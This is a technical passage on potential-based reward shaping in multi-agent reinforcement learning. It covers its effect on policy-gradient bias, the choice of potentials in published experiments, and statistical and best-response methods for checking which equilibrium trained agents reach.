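Σ π(u | τ_t) ∇ log π(u | τ_t) = ∇ Σ π(u | τ_t) = ∇1 = 0.

A number subtracted in this way is called a baseline. It may depend on the full state, even if the agent can't see all of it, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's action. A baseline close to the expected return makes the gradient estimates less noisy, and a poor one makes them noisier.

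The potential that Devlin and Kudenko designed to encourage coordination is a poor baseline at s2. Suppose agent 1 always plays a in that state and agent 2 plays each action half of the time. Let θ be agent 2's log-odds of playing a. The gradient estimate for θ is half the return when agent 2 plays a, and minus half the return when it plays b. Without shaping, the returns are 10 and −10, so both samples give 5 and the estimate has no noise. With the potential of 10 at s2, the returns are 0 and −20, so the samples give 0 and 10. The average is still 5, but the estimate is now noisy. A potential of 0 at s2, the true average return, would have been ideal here.

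Most actor-critic methods don't wait for complete returns. They bootstrap, which means that they use the critic's estimate C(s') in place of the rewards still to come:

δ = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γC(s') − C(s).

An accurate critic of the shaped game has C(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). The potentials then cancel in the TD error δ, so shaping affects neither the average update nor its noise. If the critic is inaccurate, a bias remains. For example, when C starts at zero, the first updates use r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which pushes the policy towards states with high potentials. Potentials influence early learning with a Q-table in the same way.

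Such a bias can reverse the direction of learning. When both agents choose at random in the coordination game, the exact gradient moves agent 1 towards the safe branch. But if the critic's estimates are all zero, the helpful potential gives δ = +5 for going to s2 and δ = −5 for the safe branch, so agent 1 moves towards s2. Whether it keeps choosing s2 depends, as before, on how often the agents' actions match by the time the critic has adjusted to the shaping.

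Many implementations, including common versions of MAPPO, mix the two approaches through a parameter λ. At λ = 0 the update relies on the critic after one step, and at λ = 1 it uses the complete return. If the critic is still at zero, shaping adds

−Φ(s_t) + (1 − λ)[γΦ(s_{t+1}) + γ²λΦ(s_{t+2}) + …]

to the estimated advantage of an action. The first term is a harmless baseline, and the rest is the bias. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the bias in favour of going to s2 is about 1.2 if the agents then match and 0.5 if they mismatch, compared with 10 at λ = 0. A potential that strongly steers a Q-learner may therefore barely move a team that trains with a high λ.

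Shi and colleagues found that penalties for failed coordination can also move two policy-gradient methods for teams, HAPPO and HATRPO, away from the best joint action. The three-action game shows why. An agent gains 32q − 12 on average by choosing A over another action, where q is the probability that its partner plays A, so its policy initially moves away from A unless q is above 3/8. If the agent learns from complete returns, shaping doesn't change this direction on average. If it uses a bootstrapped critic that starts at zero, a potential above 4 on the success state can reverse the direction, as it does for VDN.

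A shared critic that receives the full state can learn to subtract any potential defined on that state, so its bias fades with training. If the critic receives only one agent's observations, it can't subtract a potential that depends on hidden information. The error then stays in its estimates, and the policy keeps receiving a bonus for reaching some states even after training has settled.

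## Choosing a potential that favours the intended joint behaviour

A potential can favour one joint action over another only if the two lead to different states, so it can't guide a choice in a one-shot matrix game. In the coordination game, it can favour matching over mismatching at s2. But the agents reach s4 whether they match on a or on b, so no potential over the six states can favour one convention over the other. A designer who wants the agents to settle on a has to split s4 into two states, one for matching on a and one for matching on b. The agents' tables need the same split, or the later deduction will count against both kinds of match.

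### The value function of the intended equilibrium

For a single agent, Ng and colleagues suggest using the optimal value function as the potential. The counterpart in a game is V_i(s, π\*), which is agent i's value in each state when everyone follows the intended equilibrium π\*. If the others follow π\* and agent i takes some action in state s, its average shaped reward for that step is

E[r + γV_i(s', π\*)] − V_i(s, π\*).

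This is how much the action gains or loses in the long run compared with following π\*. If π\* is an equilibrium at every state, this amount is zero for the actions π\* prescribes and zero or negative for any other. The agent can therefore judge an action by its immediate reward.

A single-agent problem has one optimal value function, but a game can have a different one for each equilibrium. The coordination game has these two, with γ = 1 and the payoff arriving as the agents leave s4, s5 or s6:

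| State | Value if the agents match at s2 | Value if they take the safe branch and would toss coins at s2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 10 | 9 |
| s2 | 10 | 0 |
| s3 and s6 | 9 | 9 |
| s4 | 10 | 10 |
| s5 | −10 | −10 |

With the first column as the potential, agent 1 receives 0 for going to s2 and −1 for taking the safe branch; with the second column, it receives −9 and 0 for the same choices. The designer must therefore choose which equilibrium to aim for before computing the potential. In games where the agents' interests differ, each agent also has its own value function for each equilibrium.

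Even the right value function can be a poor potential for getting agents to coordinate. Suppose both agents use the first column, start with shaped estimates of zero, have a learning rate of 0.5, and choose greedily with random tie-breaking. A match earns a shaped reward of 0, which equals their current estimates, so they are no more likely to repeat the action. Eventually they mismatch. Each agent then lowers its estimate for the action it played by 10 and switches, so they mismatch again. Both actions at s2 now have equally low estimates. On the next visit, agent 1's estimate for going to s2 falls to −5, while its estimate for the safe branch never falls below −1, so it stops going to s2, however many times the agents had matched before.

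The helpful potential that Devlin and Kudenko used in 2011 avoids this because it is inaccurate. It assigns 15 to s4, which is 5 too high, so after one match both agents prefer the action they just played. It assigns 0 to s3, which is 9 too low, so agent 1 goes through more mismatches before it tries the safe branch. A potential meant to select an equilibrium should overstate the value of the intended outcome and understate the value of the alternatives for about as long as the agents need to learn their parts in the intended outcome.

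### Hand-written heuristics in simulated football

Designers rarely know the value function of the equilibrium they want, so most potentials are rules of thumb, the simplest being distance to a goal. Devlin tested this potential on two agents crossing a small grid to separate goals, where they mainly had to avoid obstacles and each other. Independent Q-learners reached the same performance with or without shaping, but shaping got them there sooner. Joint-action Q-learners with the same settings failed to learn a suitable policy without shaping but learned a good one with it.

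In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) used simulated football, which requires more coordination. Keepers try to keep the ball within a small area while a team of takers, with one fewer player, tries to win it. The task is usually called KeepAway when the keepers learn and TakeAway when the takers learn. The opposing team follows a fixed program.

In the KeepAway experiments in Devlin's fuller account, three keepers learned where to stand when they didn't have the ball, on a pitch 20 metres square. Their potential was twice the sum of the distances from the keeper nearest the ball to its two teammates. This favours spreading out, which gives the keeper with the ball more passing angles and stops one taker from marking two keepers at once. Over 30 runs, the shaped keepers held the ball significantly longer with one description of the state (p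 = 10⁻⁸). With another description, p was 0.07, which Devlin calls significant although it misses the usual 5% threshold.

In TakeAway, the takers chose between tackling the keeper with the ball and marking another keeper. They lost 1 point per time step and gained 10 for winning the ball. Devlin compared three heuristics. The first rewarded takers for staying apart. The second gave them roles by attaching a potential to actions. For the designated tackler, tackling had a higher potential than marking, so the tackler gained 5 points for switching to tackling and lost 5 for switching back. The designated markers had the opposite potentials. The third heuristic combined the first two.

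| Players | Pitch | Outcome for shaped takers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 takers, 3 keepers | 20 m and 30 m | No significant difference from unshaped takers |
| 2 takers, 3 keepers | 40 m | Better at first, level after 2 hours of training, worse after 8 |
| 2 takers, 3 keepers | 50 m | Better for about 8 hours, then roughly level |
| 3 takers, 4 keepers | 40 m | Best final result with separation |
| 3 takers, 4 keepers | 50 m | All shaped teams better; separation learned fastest |
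| 4 takers, 5 keepers | 40 m and 50 m | Best final result with separation |

The small pitches left little room for improvement. On the 20-metre pitch, takers trained without shaping won the ball in 4.8 seconds on average, while the standard hand-coded takers needed about 15.

The result for two takers on the 40-metre pitch is the most useful for a designer. All three heuristics helped early on, but all three shaped teams finished behind the unshaped takers. Someone who stopped training after an hour would have concluded that the heuristics worked. Devlin attributes the result to the shaped takers converging on a different, worse joint policy because the heuristics suited that pitch badly. The same heuristics did no lasting harm on a pitch only 10 metres wider, so a good result in one version of a task is weak evidence about another.

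The roles were designed for one tackler and one marker. Two takers mostly kept to these roles but left them when that was advantageous. With three or four takers there were several markers, and the potential didn't distinguish between marking one keeper and marking another, so the markers kept changing targets and were hard to coordinate with. A role potential for a larger team should specify which keeper each marker covers.

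These experiments used γ = 1, and Devlin's description doesn't mention deducting the final potential. Without that deduction, each keeper would have kept 2 points for every metre of separation when its team lost the ball, in a game where a typical episode lasted under ten seconds. Devlin measured possession directly, so the increase would still be real, but part of it could have come from the shaping changing the game.

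### Potentials from plans

A plan already lists the states an agent should pass through, so a designer can convert it into a potential automatically. Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with STRIPS, a standard notation that describes each action by what must be true before it and what it changes. The potential is

Φ(s) = ω × (number of the plan step that s corresponds to),

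where ω is a scaling factor. An agent that wanders off the plan keeps the potential of the last plan state it reached, so exploring costs it almost nothing. The potential is zero at the end of the episode.

In the test Devlin describes, two agents collect six flags from a building with seven rooms and then go to an exit. Once both have left, each receives 100 points for every flag that either of them collected. A discount factor of 0.99 gives them a reason to hurry. Each agent observes only its own position and the flags it has picked up.

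A joint plan divides the flags between the agents, with agent 1 taking A and B and agent 2 taking the other four. With individual plans, each agent plans as if it were alone, so both intend to collect all six. Joint plans require someone to know both agents' goals and coordinate them, but agents can make individual plans without sharing information.

Over 30 runs, teams with joint plans consistently collected all six flags and did significantly better than every other team. Teams with individual plans did better than teams without shaping. Typically, agent 1 ignored its individual plan and walked straight to the exit, leaving agent 2 to collect every flag. The team still received the full 600 points, but later, so they were discounted more heavily.

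This outcome may well be an equilibrium. Agent 2 doesn't observe which flags agent 1 has taken, so if agent 1 started to help, agent 2 would still go looking for the missing flags and might not know what to do without them. When agent 1 did help, it took the last flag or two on agent 2's route and not the first ones on its own, which would have disrupted agent 2 least.

Devlin tried several ways of reducing the conflict:

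- Paying each agent only for its own flags got agent 1 to take part, but the team no longer collected all the flags, even with joint plans.
- Starting every estimate at 600, the largest possible reward, encouraged exploration and narrowed the gap to joint plans without closing it. The improvement for individual plans had a p-value of 0.064. With twelve flags, learning took so long that Devlin completed only one run.
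- Shortening the plans so that they overlapped less, and later, also helped. When each agent planned for four flags, only two were in both plans. But choosing plans that overlap less already requires some coordination.

With twelve flags and three agents, both kinds of plan remained about as effective as with two agents. Teams with no shaping got worse, as did teams whose potential only counted the flags each agent had collected. That potential encourages an agent to collect flags, which it would learn to do anyway, but doesn't indicate which flags to leave for its teammates.

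### The counterfactual as a potential

Plans and heuristics both require knowledge of the task. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to generate a potential without it, using difference rewards. Their version removes the agent from the calculation instead of giving it a default action:

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G(z) is the team's reward and the counterfactual G(z₋ᵢ) is what the team would have received without agent i. Their paper combines this idea with shaping in two ways:

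| Method | Reward for agent i | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) | G + γΦ_i(s') − Φ_i(s) | Φ_i(s) = G(s₋ᵢ), computed automatically |
| Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP) | D_i + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | Hand-written |

CaP preserves the equilibria of the team's original game if the potential is zero when play ends, as in the published algorithm. DRiP preserves only the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which can differ from the original ones when play lasts several steps. Devlin and colleagues infer from Ng and colleagues' converse that such games exist. They give no example, but a small one is easy to construct. Agent 1 can open a door for agent 2, who then earns the team 10 alone. If the door stays shut, agent 2 earns 5 and agent 1 adds 1, so the team earns only 6. But agent 1's difference reward is 10 − 10 = 0 with the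 door open and 6 − 5 = 1 with it shut, so it leaves the door shut. This can't happen in a matrix game, because agent 1's action doesn't affect what the others would earn without agent 1.

In the first test, a crowding problem, 100 agents choose among five sections of a beach. A section with x agents contributes xe^(−x/7) to the team's reward, and this contribution is highest at x = 7. An even split of 20 agents per section gives a total of 5.7. The best arrangement puts 7 agents on each of four sections and the remaining 72 on the fifth, for a total of 10.3. Independent learners have no obvious way of deciding who goes to the crowded section. The main hand-written potential resolves this by giving each agent 10 points of potential at its assigned section in the best arrangement.

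When episodes lasted one move, DRiP with this potential converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone and reached the best result of any method. CaP did better than the plain team reward but worse than the team reward with the hand-written potential. When episodes lasted five moves, CaP outperformed both, but DRiP was still the best method.

Devlin and colleagues also varied the heuristic in the one-move version. With the team reward, a potential that encouraged all 100 agents to go to the middle section gave the best final result, ahead of the detailed assignment. A potential that encouraged agents to join slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final result with either kind of reward. DRiP performed better with bad heuristics, and even with this worst one, its final result matched that of the team reward with its best heuristic.

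The second test placed four agents on a grid with four points to observe, one worth five times as much as each of the others. The hand-written potential was the distance from the centre, where the agents started. On a 100 × 100 grid where moves failed 5% of the time, difference rewards alone did worse than rewarding each agent for its own observations. Adding the potential to difference rewards raised their result by 196%, making it the best of any method. The potential contained no information about where the valuable points were, so it probably helped by getting the agents to leave the centre.

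It's less clear why CaP works. Devlin and colleagues argue that it encourages an agent to be in states where its teammates do well. But in both tests the agents observe only their own position, so nothing an agent does during an episode affects where its teammates go. The counterfactual is therefore the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can't use it to learn which of its actions are better.

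Extra exploration is a more likely explanation. An agent receives the counterfactual when it enters a part of the beach, but its estimate for that part reflects the later deduction only after several visits. The agent therefore overestimates places it has rarely visited. Random potentials may have improved coordination in the 2012 experiments for a similar reason. A control using counterfactuals from unrelated episodes would show whether their content matters.

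Even so, CaP is the safer choice if the equilibria of the original game matter. Devlin and colleagues recommend it for that case and DRiP when only performance matters. A designer who uses DRiP should check that the difference rewards themselves don't discourage agents from helping each other, as in the door example.

### Descriptions in words

A good football formation is easier to describe in words than to score numerically. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, to convert such descriptions into potentials. At each step, a program draws the pitch from above, with the players as coloured dots. CLIP turns the picture and a sentence, such as "Three blue formation lines are parallel and have proper spacing," into two vectors. The potential is the cosine of the angle between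 them, which is higher when the picture fits the sentence better. To make the formation visible, the program also draws the formation lines and the area each team covers.

The designers wrote seven sentences on topics such as attack, defence, dribbling and passing. Every 50 training epochs, a larger model takes a video replay and the recent training record as input and selects the next sentence. Switching sentences is safe only between episodes, but the published pseudocode places the switch inside the loop over time steps.

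The tests used full eleven-a-side matches in Google Research Football, with a reward only for scoring and up to 3,000 steps per episode. The shaped team learned with MAPPO for 300 epochs, or about 28 million steps. Against the harder built-in opponent, it won more often than teams trained with plain MAPPO, two other multi-agent methods, or MAPPO with a potential based on where attacks had led to goals at the 2018 World Cup. It also finished ahead against the easier opponent, but most of the other teams learned faster.

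A comparison of single sentences is more relevant to choosing a potential. Teams trained on the attacking sentence took many shots and scored with a high share of them, while teams trained on the dribbling sentence completed many passes. The wording evidently influenced what the agents learned, but imperfectly, since the dribbling sentence produced passing. The paper's explanation is that passing is a good way to avoid losing the ball. Part of the difficulty is that a potential scores one state at a time, and a still picture can barely show whether a team "is passing", though it can show whether a formation is tidy.

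The plain MAPPO teams tended to send one player towards goal with the ball while the others drifted to the edge of the pitch. The paper calls this a local optimum and credits the potential with avoiding it. That is plausible, but higher win rates and better-looking football don't establish whether either team had reached an equilibrium. An additional experiment on a simpler scenario used the same random seed for every method, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

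### A shaped agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A game with one state can have useful potentials if the agents play it repeatedly and remember the last round. The state is then the previous joint action, so different joint actions lead to different states. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) studied this case in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

With γ = 0.9 and the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner), one equilibrium is to cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation and to defect after anything else. Its value is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 after mutual cooperation and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 otherwise. Always defecting is another equilibrium, but its value is 10 in every state, so using that value function as a potential does not help agents choose between actions.

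With the first as its potential, an agent that has not just cooperated with its partner receives these shaped rewards for the next round:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + 27 − 10 = 20 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 + 9 − 10 = 4 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |

In the first updates, cooperating now yields more reward than defecting if the partner cooperates, which was not the case in the original game. Defecting still yields slightly more if the partner defects. The table resembles a stag hunt, so the agent has a reason to try cooperating but no reason to continue with a partner that keeps defecting.

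In experiments by Babes and colleagues, shaped agents led adaptive opponents to cooperate stably and learned a best response when the opponent's strategy was fixed. Better-known approaches achieved only one of these results. The experiments are preliminary and cover one small game, but they show that a designer who controls only one of the agents can influence which outcome both reach.

The potential doesn't make the agent cooperate permanently. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, compared with 30 for cooperating. Shaping leaves the agent's best responses unchanged, so if it explores for long enough, it should learn to defect against this partner.

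### Searching for a potential automatically

Mguni and colleagues propose choosing the added reward by automated search. A designer describes the reward with a few adjustable parameters, trains simulated agents with one setting until they converge, and scores the result, for example by the agents' total welfare. Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation, then suggests the next setting to try. To select an equilibrium, the designer restricts the search to rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged and looks for the one that leads the agents to the best equilibrium.

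The method assumes that the game is a Markov potential game, that the designer knows the agents' own rewards or has a good approximation of them, and that the simulated agents reach an equilibrium in every trial. A team with a common reward easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet because independent Q-learners can settle on the safe branch of the coordination game without reaching an equilibrium.

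The condition that Mguni and colleagues state for preserving the equilibria is too weak. It requires the added reward to have a constant total over all agents, when it should require a constant total for each agent. For example, shaping could make a lone defector pay 3 to its partner in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The payments add up to zero, so they meet the condition. But the lone defector now gets 2 and its partner 3, so each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and the original equilibrium is gone. Mguni and colleagues give potential-based shaping as a special case, but they let the potential depend on the agents' actions, which leaves a term that depends on the first joint action. An ordinary potential, which depends only on the state, avoids both problems.

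Their search also relies on the equilibria changing smoothly with the parameters. Potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria fixed, but a small change in the potential can move the agents into a different basin of attraction, and the outcome then jumps from one equilibrium to another. The share of training runs that reach the intended equilibrium would be a smoother score, but measuring it takes many runs for each potential tried.

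The published experiments don't test this version of the method, because their tolls and other incentives deliberately change the equilibria. They do give an idea of how much computation it might need. The search for tolls on the London network took 150 trials, and the agents' learning curves ran to 6,000 iterations.

Someone who controls the agents and can simulate them this thoroughly could simply keep the best policies found in the simulation. Searching for a potential makes more sense when the real agents will learn for themselves. But a potential affects which equilibrium the agents learn only through the way they learn, so one that works for the simulated learners may fail for real ones with a different learning rate or exploration schedule.

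### How large to make the potential

Multiplying a potential by a constant leaves the equilibria unchanged but can determine whether the potential helps. If the potential is much smaller than the payoffs, the first few rewards outweigh it. If it is much larger, the agents take a long time to correct for it.

In the coordination game, the correction time grows more slowly than the potential. With a learning rate of 0.01, the helpful potential gives s4 a starting value of 15, which takes about 160 visits to come within 1 of the true value of 10. Multiplying the potential by ten raises the starting value to 150, and the agents need about 490 visits. A designer who is confident in the potential can therefore make it fairly large. If the potential is misleading, the tenfold increase makes the agents spend three times as long learning from it, and they may settle on a worse outcome in that time.

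No single weight worked best across the experiments. When Devlin combined roles and separation for two takers, the best weight for separation was 3 on the 40-metre pitch and 0.25 on the 50-metre pitch. In the football matches with CLIP, where the potential cannot exceed 1 and a goal is worth 1, a weight of 0.5 gave a higher win rate than 0.1 or 1. For the flag-collecting task, Devlin set the largest potential equal to the largest possible reward. This is a reasonable starting point, and it makes comparisons between heuristics fairer because no heuristic benefits merely from having a larger potential.

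The overall level of a potential matters as well as the differences between states. A fixed potential has the same effect as setting the initial Q-values, so Devlin could have obtained the same exploration in the flag-collecting task by adding 600 to the potential of every non-final state. If a potential is positive everywhere, changing its scale therefore changes both the agents' preference between states and their optimism. Subtracting the average potential before scaling keeps these effects largely separate.

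### Shaping one agent or all of them

The invariance theorem allows a designer to shape any subset of the agents, but shaping all of them can make them react to failure in the same way. In the coordination game, for example, both agents can switch actions after a mismatch and so mismatch again.

If only agent 1 has the helpful potential, agent 2's estimates are still all zero after the first mismatch. Agent 1 switches and agent 2 chooses at random, so they match half the time. But agent 2 learns more slowly from success, because it prefers the matching action only after a second match, while a shaped agent would prefer it after the first.

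Shaping only agent 2 would be less useful, because agent 1 decides whether the pair goes to s2, and a potential that only agent 2 receives does not attract agent 1 there. A designer who can shape only one agent should choose one whose actions determine whether the others get to practise the intended behaviour.

When all agents have potentials, the designer must also decide whether to give them the same one. Separate potentials can divide the work, as the joint plans did for the flag collectors, but they must specify the whole division. The takers' roles did not specify which keeper each marker should follow, and in the larger teams a shared potential that favoured staying apart worked better.

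## Testing which equilibrium was reached and what may be claimed

A good potential makes the intended joint behaviour more likely, but the designer must still verify that the agents learned it. A rising reward curve is poor evidence, because teams at different equilibria can earn almost the same return. A proper test involves recording what each trained team does, checking whether any agent could gain by deviating, and repeating the training enough times to estimate how often the intended behaviour appears.

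### Classifying each run

After training, the designer should switch off learning and shaping, let the agents play, and score them on the original reward. Exploration should normally be off too, so that the test covers the policies the agents will use. Agents trained with potential-based advice must still add the potential back when they choose an action, because that correction is part of their policy.

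The mean return can hide a mixture of equilibria. In the coordination game with a safe payoff of 9, suppose 72% of teams coordinate and the rest take the safe branch. Their mean return is 0.72 × 10 + 0.28 × 9 = 9.72. Teams that all go to s2 but mismatch in 1.4% of episodes have the same mean, since 10 − 20 × 0.014 = 9.72. Only the first group has an equilibrium-selection problem.

Sorting the runs into categories chosen in advance is more informative. For this game, the categories could be matching on a, matching on b, the safe branch, mismatching, and no settled behaviour. A team might count as settled if it takes the same route in at least 95 of 100 test episodes. For teams on the safe branch, the designer also needs to know what agent 2 would do at s2, and can find out by starting a few test episodes there.

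Whether matching on a and matching on b should count as the same result depends on whether agents from different training runs will ever work together. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents that score 1 for sending the same symbol. One run may settle on 0 and another on 1. Both teams score 1, but an agent from the first run paired with one from the second scores 0. Pairing agents from different runs to test them is called cross-play. In the coordination game, a mismatched pair would get −10.

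Devlin and Kudenko reported the mean share of the last 100 episodes in which teams coordinated, not the number of runs that ended in coordination. Their 72% could in principle describe 100 teams that each coordinated 72% of the time. The 100% and 0% in the shaped groups make it more likely that some teams almost always coordinated and others almost never did, but a count of runs would have shown which was the case.

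Teams can all reach an equilibrium and still lose reward by settling on the worse one. *DICE* formalises this loss. If one equilibrium is worth Δ less than another, and learning keeps selecting it with probability at least p₀, the expected loss grows by at least p₀Δ per round. With the 2011 figures, this bound is 0.28 per episode. In the 2012 version, where the safe payoff was 5 and over 90% of unshaped teams failed to coordinate, it is more than 4.5.

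### Four comparison groups

To find out what a potential contributed, the designer needs four other groups with the same learner, exploration schedule and training time.

| Comparison group | Expected result | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | The baseline frequency of each behaviour | A baseline near 100% leaves shaping nothing to improve |
| Q-tables that start at the potentials | The same as with shaping | A fault in the code, or a learner to which the equivalence doesn't apply |
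| A misleading potential with the same range and average | The intended behaviour less often than with the helpful potential | Extra optimism or noise is helping, not the knowledge in the potential |
| The misleading numbers as bonuses the agents keep | Whatever behaviour the bonuses make best | Training is too short, or the bonuses too small, to reveal a changed game |

The second group requires a fixed potential. With a neural network, the designer adds the potential to the network's output instead of to a table.

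The last two groups are most useful when compared with each other. With values of 5, 10 and 30 at s1, s2 and s5, only the teams with the bonuses, not those with the potential, should learn to mismatch. If both groups mismatch, the supposed potential is probably not cancelling.

*ARMS* compares its learned reward with no shaping and with a hand-designed potential. These comparisons can measure an improvement in learning speed, but showing how much the content of the shaping signal matters would also require a comparison with a misleading signal.

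### How many runs to make

Each independent training run counts as one observation, however many test episodes follow it. Running a thousand episodes with one trained team shows precisely how that team behaves but gives almost no information about what the next team will learn.

Cooperative multi-agent experiments often have very few runs. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) reports that researchers used to make 10 to 20 runs on an older StarCraft benchmark, but usually made only about five on its successor, SMAC. The paper recommends ten, which may be enough to compare average returns when runs are similar, but is too few to estimate how often a team reaches one equilibrium instead of another.

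With 72 successes in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 62% to 80%. With 10 successes in 10, the interval still extends a long way down. A method with success rate r succeeds ten times in a row with probability r¹⁰, and the exact lower bound is the rate at which this probability is 2.5%:

r = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69.

If a method always works, ten runs will give ten successes, but that result is still compatible with the 72% success rate of the unshaped teams in 2011.

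The table shows how more runs support stronger claims. Its last column gives the chance that Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions in small samples, finds a significant difference at the two-sided 5% level. This assumes that the shaped method always succeeds, the unshaped one succeeds 72% of the time, and both have the same number of runs.

| Runs per group | Lower bound if every shaped run succeeds | Chance of detecting the difference |
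|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 2% |
| 10 | 69% | 12% |
| 20 | 83% | 70% |
| 30 | 88% | 88% |
| 100 | 96% | almost 100% |

Thirty runs per group are therefore a sensible minimum for an effect as large as the one in 2011, and smaller effects need more.

The designer should also make the final runs with new random seeds after choosing the potential. Suppose ten useless potentials all leave the success rate at 72%, and the designer runs each one ten times. The chance that at least one succeeds in all ten runs is about 32%.

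### The best-response test

Classifying runs by behaviour doesn't establish that the agents are at an equilibrium. For that, the designer has to look for profitable deviations:

1. Freeze all the trained policies and measure each agent's average return on the original reward.
2. Replace one agent with a new learner and train it on the original reward while the others stay frozen.
3. Measure the new agent's return on fresh episodes and subtract the old agent's return. The difference is the gain from deviating.
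4. Repeat this for each of the other agents.

Freezing the other agents gives the new learner an ordinary single-agent problem, so standard algorithms apply. Garrido-Merchán points out that if the partners have memory, as recurrent networks do, that memory is part of the state. A new learner that can't observe it may need memory of its own.

The largest of these gains is the ε of an ε-equilibrium, the standard that *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) uses. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds the gains together instead. The largest gain is easier to interpret, because the sum tends to grow with the number of agents. In the coordination game the exact gains are:

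| Final joint policy | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both match at s2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe branch; agent 2 would play a at s2 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe branch; agent 2 would toss a coin at s2 | 0 | 0 |
| The agents mismatch at s2 | 20 | 20 |

The second row shows why the new learner should start from scratch and explore widely. A learner that inherits the old agent's outdated estimates may never visit s2, and so never discover that its partner is now reliable.

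Stable policies do not guarantee that a team has reached an equilibrium. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) retrained three randomly selected agents, one at a time, from new parameters. In some settings their average reward rose by up to 20%, even though the original policies had stabilized. These gains showed that the population was not at an equilibrium, but finding no gains in three agents would have been much weaker evidence that it was. If one agent in a hundred has a profitable deviation, a random sample of three misses it 97% of the time. Where agents have different roles, the sample should include at least one agent from each role.

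The test also can't distinguish good equilibria from bad ones. In the climbing game, both agents have zero gain at the worse equilibrium and at the better one.

### When the new learner is imperfect

A measured gain is only a lower bound, apart from sampling noise, because a better learner might have found a better deviation. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured the shortfall in two-player zero-sum games where the exact answer is known. In two small games, learned best responses found between 86% and almost 100% of the available gain. The results were less consistent in a simplified form of Texas hold'em poker, where they also tried a method based on a poker-specific rule of thumb:

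| Frozen player | Share found by the learned response | Share found by the poker-specific method |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of the gain against one opponent, but the better of the two recovered at least 98.9% of it in every case. Trying several kinds of deviation and keeping the best is therefore worthwhile. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) does this, and its candidates include a learner trained for 600 episodes, the first 150 with exploration bonuses. The paper reports the larger of the two players' gains and sets negative values to zero. When the estimates are noisy, this makes the average gap positive even at an exact equilibrium, so a small positive value isn't proof of a profitable deviation.

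A learner can also fail to find a deviation because the problem is too hard for it. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' learner beat an agent trained on 50,000 batches of data but not agents trained on 100,000 or more. Those stronger agents were far from perfect, since even after 400,000 batches they couldn't beat the higher levels of the chess program Stockfish. The learner probably never won a game against them early on, so it had nothing to learn from.

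The experiments on large games ran for a day on 68 specialised processors. In a small game, an exact calculation is better and much faster. In Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to learn a best response and 30 microseconds to compute one exactly.

If the new learner comes within η of the best possible return, the true gain lies between the measured gain and the measured gain plus η. Because of this kind of error, the best responses with accuracy η in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) certify only a 2η-equilibrium. In the coordination game, where payoffs range from −10 to 10, an error of 1 is enough to hide the profitable deviation from the safe branch.

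The designer rarely knows η, but can test the learner on a case with a known answer. In the coordination game, this case could be a hand-written team that takes the safe branch while agent 2 plans to play a. If the learner doesn't find the gain of 1 in this case, it can't be used to certify any other safe team.

The same episodes can also be used to check the shaping code. For any deviation, the gain in shaped return should equal the gain in original return, within sampling error, provided both returns are discounted with the learner's γ and the old and new policies start from the same states. With the helpful potential, for example, agent 1's gain from leaving the safe branch to match at s2 should be 1 in both returns. If the code omits the final deduction, the shaped gain is 20 − 4 = 16, and the extra 15 is the potential left over at s4.

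### What each result supports

The claim that shaping "preserves the equilibria" may mean several things, each requiring different evidence. The claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The intended behaviour is still an equilibrium | The intended joint policy passes the best-response test in the original game, and the shaping rewards meet the conditions of the theorem. No training of the team is necessary. |
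| The learners are at some equilibrium | No agent has a meaningful gain from deviating from the final policies, after allowing for the error of the new learner. |
| The learners are at the intended equilibrium | The same, and the final behaviour falls in the intended category. |
| The learners will reach it again | The frequency of that outcome over many independent runs, with a confidence interval, for the same task, learner and settings. |

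The invariance theorem alone doesn't establish even the first claim, because the intended behaviour may not have been an equilibrium before shaping, as with the even split of traffic between two roads.

When agents share a common reward, a joint policy with the highest possible team return is always an equilibrium, because any agent that gained by deviating would raise the team's return above the maximum. The coordinated teams of 2011 earned 10, the maximum in that game, so they need no best-response test. With 100 successes in 100 runs, the result for the helpful potential supports all four claims, with a success rate of at least 96% for that learner and those settings. The safe teams earned less than the maximum, so this argument doesn't apply to them, and their routes don't support even the second claim.

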